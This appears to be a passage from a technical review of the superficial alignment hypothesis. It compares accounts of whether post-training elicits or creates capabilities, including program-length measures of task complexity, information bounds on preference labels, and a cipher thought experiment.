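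### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on the word

Zhou and colleagues claimed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues restated this more strictly, dropping "almost" for knowledge and adding that post-training teaches no new capabilities. If this stricter version also means that a few examples should take a model to its best score, their experiments count against it. The original claim is harder to refute because it allows post-training to add a little.

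In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) accepts most of the claim that a model's abilities come from pretraining but still rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis. Lambert compares a pretrained model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team starts the season with. The best teams gain more from a year of adjustments than from a new chassis, and post-training can likewise get much more performance from the same base model. The second version of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, averaged 48 on popular benchmarks, up from 35 for the first, although most of its pretraining was unchanged. Lambert makes the same argument in a 2025 Interconnects post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, but there introduces the superficial alignment hypothesis as another name for this view.

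Lambert objects partly because a few thousand demonstrations can raise scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval, but the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Lambert gives this as the reason Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. Lambert also objects to the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can lead an untuned model to write out long reasoning and score higher on many reasoning tests, which Lambert considers far from superficial even if the behavior was latent. Lambert similarly defends style, because how information is presented affects how well people learn it.

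In a November 2026 revision, Lambert limits the elicitation view to lighter post-training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining, and developers have since used more computing power for this stage. Training on a few thousand preference pairs is very light by comparison, so even the revised view implies that it mostly elicits abilities the model already has.

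### When a rare answer becomes the usual one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to distinguish elicitation from creation by looking at which behaviors a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. They call this set of behaviors the model's accessible support. Training that makes behaviors within the set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation.

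The formula for the best possible model, from the first section, shows how far elicitation alone can go. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, it gives

log(π(a|x) / π(b|x)) = log(π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)) + (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β

Suppose a model uses a sound method 1% of the time and makes a common mistake the other 99%. The first term on the right is then −4.6. If the sound method's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.1, the second term is 10 and the sum is 5.4, so the trained model uses the sound method 99.5% of the time. Anyone who had asked the model 100 times before training would probably have seen the method, even though the jump from 1% to 99.5% looks like a new ability.

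If the starting probability had been zero, no finite reward could have raised it. But language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, so the line between eliciting an ability and creating one has to depend on how many tries are allowed. A laboratory with an automatic checker can find a solution that turns up once in 1,000 tries, but someone who asks once almost certainly won't. Li and Liu accept this dependence and offer no experiment that would settle where the line falls.

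Their argument is more useful on where the answers come from, which they think matters more than the training method. Plain imitation can teach a model behavior it would almost never have sampled if the answers come from a stronger model, a search procedure or a person with new information.

### Measuring what is missing by the length of a program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a quantity in bits. A task T consists of the possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S that scores each output. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program P has a score on the task, which is the average of S(x, P(x)) over inputs x drawn from p. If δ is the target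 score, the task complexity is

C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program whose score is at least δ

C(T_δ | θ) = the same, for programs that can also use a model's weights θ

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English and plan calculations. With a good model's weights available, the program may only need to load the model and give it a suitable prompt. The reduction in the minimum program length, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. The restated hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program from scratch but only a short one given a pretrained model.

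Prompts, training data and adapters can be compared on one scale, because each can go into a Python script that adapts the model and then answers the questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the script and the file it loads, but not the software libraries or the model's weights.

For a prompt, the file contains the prompt, compressed using the model itself. A text to which the model assigns probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, so a token with probability one half takes 1 bit and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about 10. For training data, the file contains the compressed examples, and the script repeats the training every time it runs. For an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, the file contains those weights, usually at 16 bits each.

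One tuned model can be described in several ways, and only the shortest description counts. A complete tuned copy of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, takes about 50 billion bits. Storing only the changes, compressed to about one bit per parameter, would take about 3 billion bits. The mathematics examples used to train the model take only about 30 million bits.

### A few hundred bytes of adaptation

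On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Even that size may overstate what the model lacked, because the script for the prompting methods takes up 3,704 bits. If the program was a prompt, as the shortest ones mostly were, the prompt itself took only about 650 bits, or 82 bytes. That is too little to hold school mathematics, so the ability to solve these problems must have come almost entirely from pretraining.

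Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained checkpoints with the finished assistants. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. For the pretrained SmolLM3, scores kept rising until the program reached about 50 billion bits, the size of a complete retrained copy. With the finished assistants, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The weights now contained information that someone previously had to supply in the program, and a user could get good answers with almost no effort. If competence means performance a user can rely on, this is a large gain.

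The assistants' best scores were higher too. SmolLM3's maximum rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program the researchers tried brought the pretrained checkpoint up to the higher scores, which suggests that later training added something as well as making old abilities easier to reach.

Several things weaken that inference:

- The program lengths are upper bounds. A shorter or better program may exist that nobody has found, so a long program doesn't prove that the information was missing.

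- The training data for the finished assistants included material for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of their advantage.

- The pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 then read another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, so the comparison credits post-training with the effects of this stage too.

- Post-training combined several methods and tens of billions of tokens. The researchers tested no preference dataset on its own, large or small.

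They also couldn't estimate the complexity of a task without a model, so the claim that these tasks would otherwise need long programs is plausible but unmeasured.

A small change to a model can also be hard to find. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same number of parameters reached 83%. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters hold only 208 bits, but finding the right values takes a reinforcement learning run. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern across models and tasks, with training of 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovering up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. A user who doesn't have the trained values can't get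 the better performance, even if there are only a few of them.

### Do the replies meet the criticism?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to Raghavendra and colleagues that a task's difficulty depends on δ, the required level of performance. A task can be easy to do fairly well and hard to do very well, so rising scores don't contradict the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results fit this, since a program of about 150 kilobytes brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K and much larger programs hardly improved on that.

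This reconciles the two sets of results by changing the claim. Zhou and colleagues said that alignment teaches a model which formats to use. The new version allows a program to contain facts, methods or anything else, provided it is short, and a fairly large program still counts as short. The 395,000 mathematics examples available for training compress to less than 4 megabytes, compared with about 32 terabytes of pretraining text for SmolLM3. By that standard, the roughly 7,500 solutions Raghavendra and colleagues used would be a small addition, and the gains they reported as evidence against the hypothesis would support it.

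The researchers set no threshold for what counts as a short program or a high score, because they see no principled way to choose one. As a result, almost no single experiment could refute the new hypothesis. It is clearer and better supported than the old one, but it differs from the claim that the critics attacked.

Chen and colleagues concluded that reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge, because retraining only the final layer recovered just part of the gain in mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this method gives neither short programs nor high scores, and that they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear layer can extract. They are right about the amount of information, since a short prompt does better than a large retrained matrix.

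Chen and colleagues asked what kind of change a model needs. A prompt affects the computation in every layer, while a new final layer changes only how the result is turned into an output. An improvement can therefore need very little information and still depend on different processing throughout the network.

### How much can 3,000 labels add?

Neither team applied its measure to preference pairs alone, but counting program length gives a simple limit on them. The following example is invented.

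A developer has a model write two answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and a judge marks the better one. A program with the model's weights, the prompts and the random seeds used for sampling can reproduce all 6,000 answers, but not the judge's choices. Each choice is one bit, so the labels add at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, beyond the prompts and seeds.

The 3,000 labels may add much less. If the judge always picks the longer answer, one short rule can replace them all. The labels can add somewhat more if the developer samples 16 answers per prompt and keeps the best and worst. There are 16 × 15 = 240 ways to choose those two, so each choice carries up to 7.9 bits, and 3,000 choices carry up to about 23,700 bits.

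Specifying a date of birth within a known century takes about 15 bits, so 3,000 bits of labels could convey at most about 200 such dates, and only if they conveyed nothing else. The labels therefore can't be the source of a broad rise in knowledge. But they could easily specify which of a model's existing ways of solving a problem it should use, and this might double its accuracy.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why one example can have such a large effect. Someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" might want "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can already give all three needs only one example to know which is wanted. On average, a yes/no label can supply at most one bit about the underlying rule. This is consistent with the paper's formal limit on what an example contributes to its measure, but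 one passage says that such a label can supply many bits.

If a stronger model wrote the chosen answers, the program can't regenerate them from the weaker model's weights and seeds, so it has to store the text. At 300 tokens per answer and an average of 1 bit per token, the 3,000 chosen answers take 900,000 bits, 300 times as much as the labels. Much of this is wording, but some may be facts or steps that the weaker model would almost never have produced. The weaker model may not learn all of it through preference training, but two preference datasets of the same size can still differ greatly in how much a model could learn from them.

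### A new ability from 88 bits

If a few thousand bits are enough to produce a large gain, it is tempting to conclude that the model learned nothing new. An invented cipher shows why this doesn't follow. Here is the complete lesson:

"Replace the letters a to z, in order, with MQZTBXRAWKFPDYJVCNHSGLUEOI."

In this cipher, "four hundred" becomes "XJGN AGYTNBT". The alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, so specifying this one takes about 88 bits, or 11 bytes. Before seeing the lesson, a model could only guess how to encode the phrase. The phrase has eight different letters, so a random guess at their replacements has a 1 in 63 billion chance of being right. The model didn't have the ability, so no realistic number of samples would reveal it. After the lesson, a model that can follow the rule carefully can encode any message.

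If the task is now to solve school mathematics problems and write the answers in the cipher, a program that does this without a model must be at least about as long as one for ordinary school mathematics. A program that can use a capable model needs only the usual prompt and the lesson. Because that program is short, the task supports the hypothesis as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it. By Li and Liu's test, however, learning the task counts as gaining a new capability, because the untuned model couldn't have reached the answers by sampling.

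The model learned English, arithmetic and how to follow a rule in pretraining, and it got the key from the lesson. A small dataset limits how much of an ability can be new, but it doesn't rule out that some of it is. A thousand examples can contain a notation, a missing step or a few hundred facts, though not everything that school mathematics requires.

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn a cipher from examples without being told the rule. They replaced some of the words in product reviews and other texts, and put labelled examples in the prompt. In one version, each word always had the same replacement, so "school" might always become "apple". In the control, the same words received a new random replacement each time, so there was no cipher to learn. With 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the fixed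 cipher and 64.7% under the random one. With 50 examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%.

The cipher was random, so the model can't have learned it in pretraining. It may have improved without decoding the reviews, just by noticing that a particular replacement word tends to appear in positive ones. The effect was small or absent on a test of pronouns. The learning took place in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, but a few dozen examples still taught the model something it couldn't have known.

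The total amount of information may therefore reveal less than how learning progresses. Donoway and colleagues record how many bits a model needs to predict each training answer before learning from it, then subtract from each count the average number the finished model needs on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length. If three training answers require 5, 3 and 1 bits, and the finished model averages 1 bit per new answer, the sum is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 bits.

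*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, found in experiments that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. The paper predicts that when training elicits an ability, the average information per example falls from the start, because the first examples provide most of it. When training teaches an ability, the average may rise first, because the model has to learn several pieces before it can use any of them on new problems. The paper reports that teaching a model multiplication beforehand changed a later task from the second pattern to the first, and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

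A model picks up the layout of the answers before it gets better at the task, which can distort the curve. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens that give the answer. Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning, and they say extending it to preference training will take further work.
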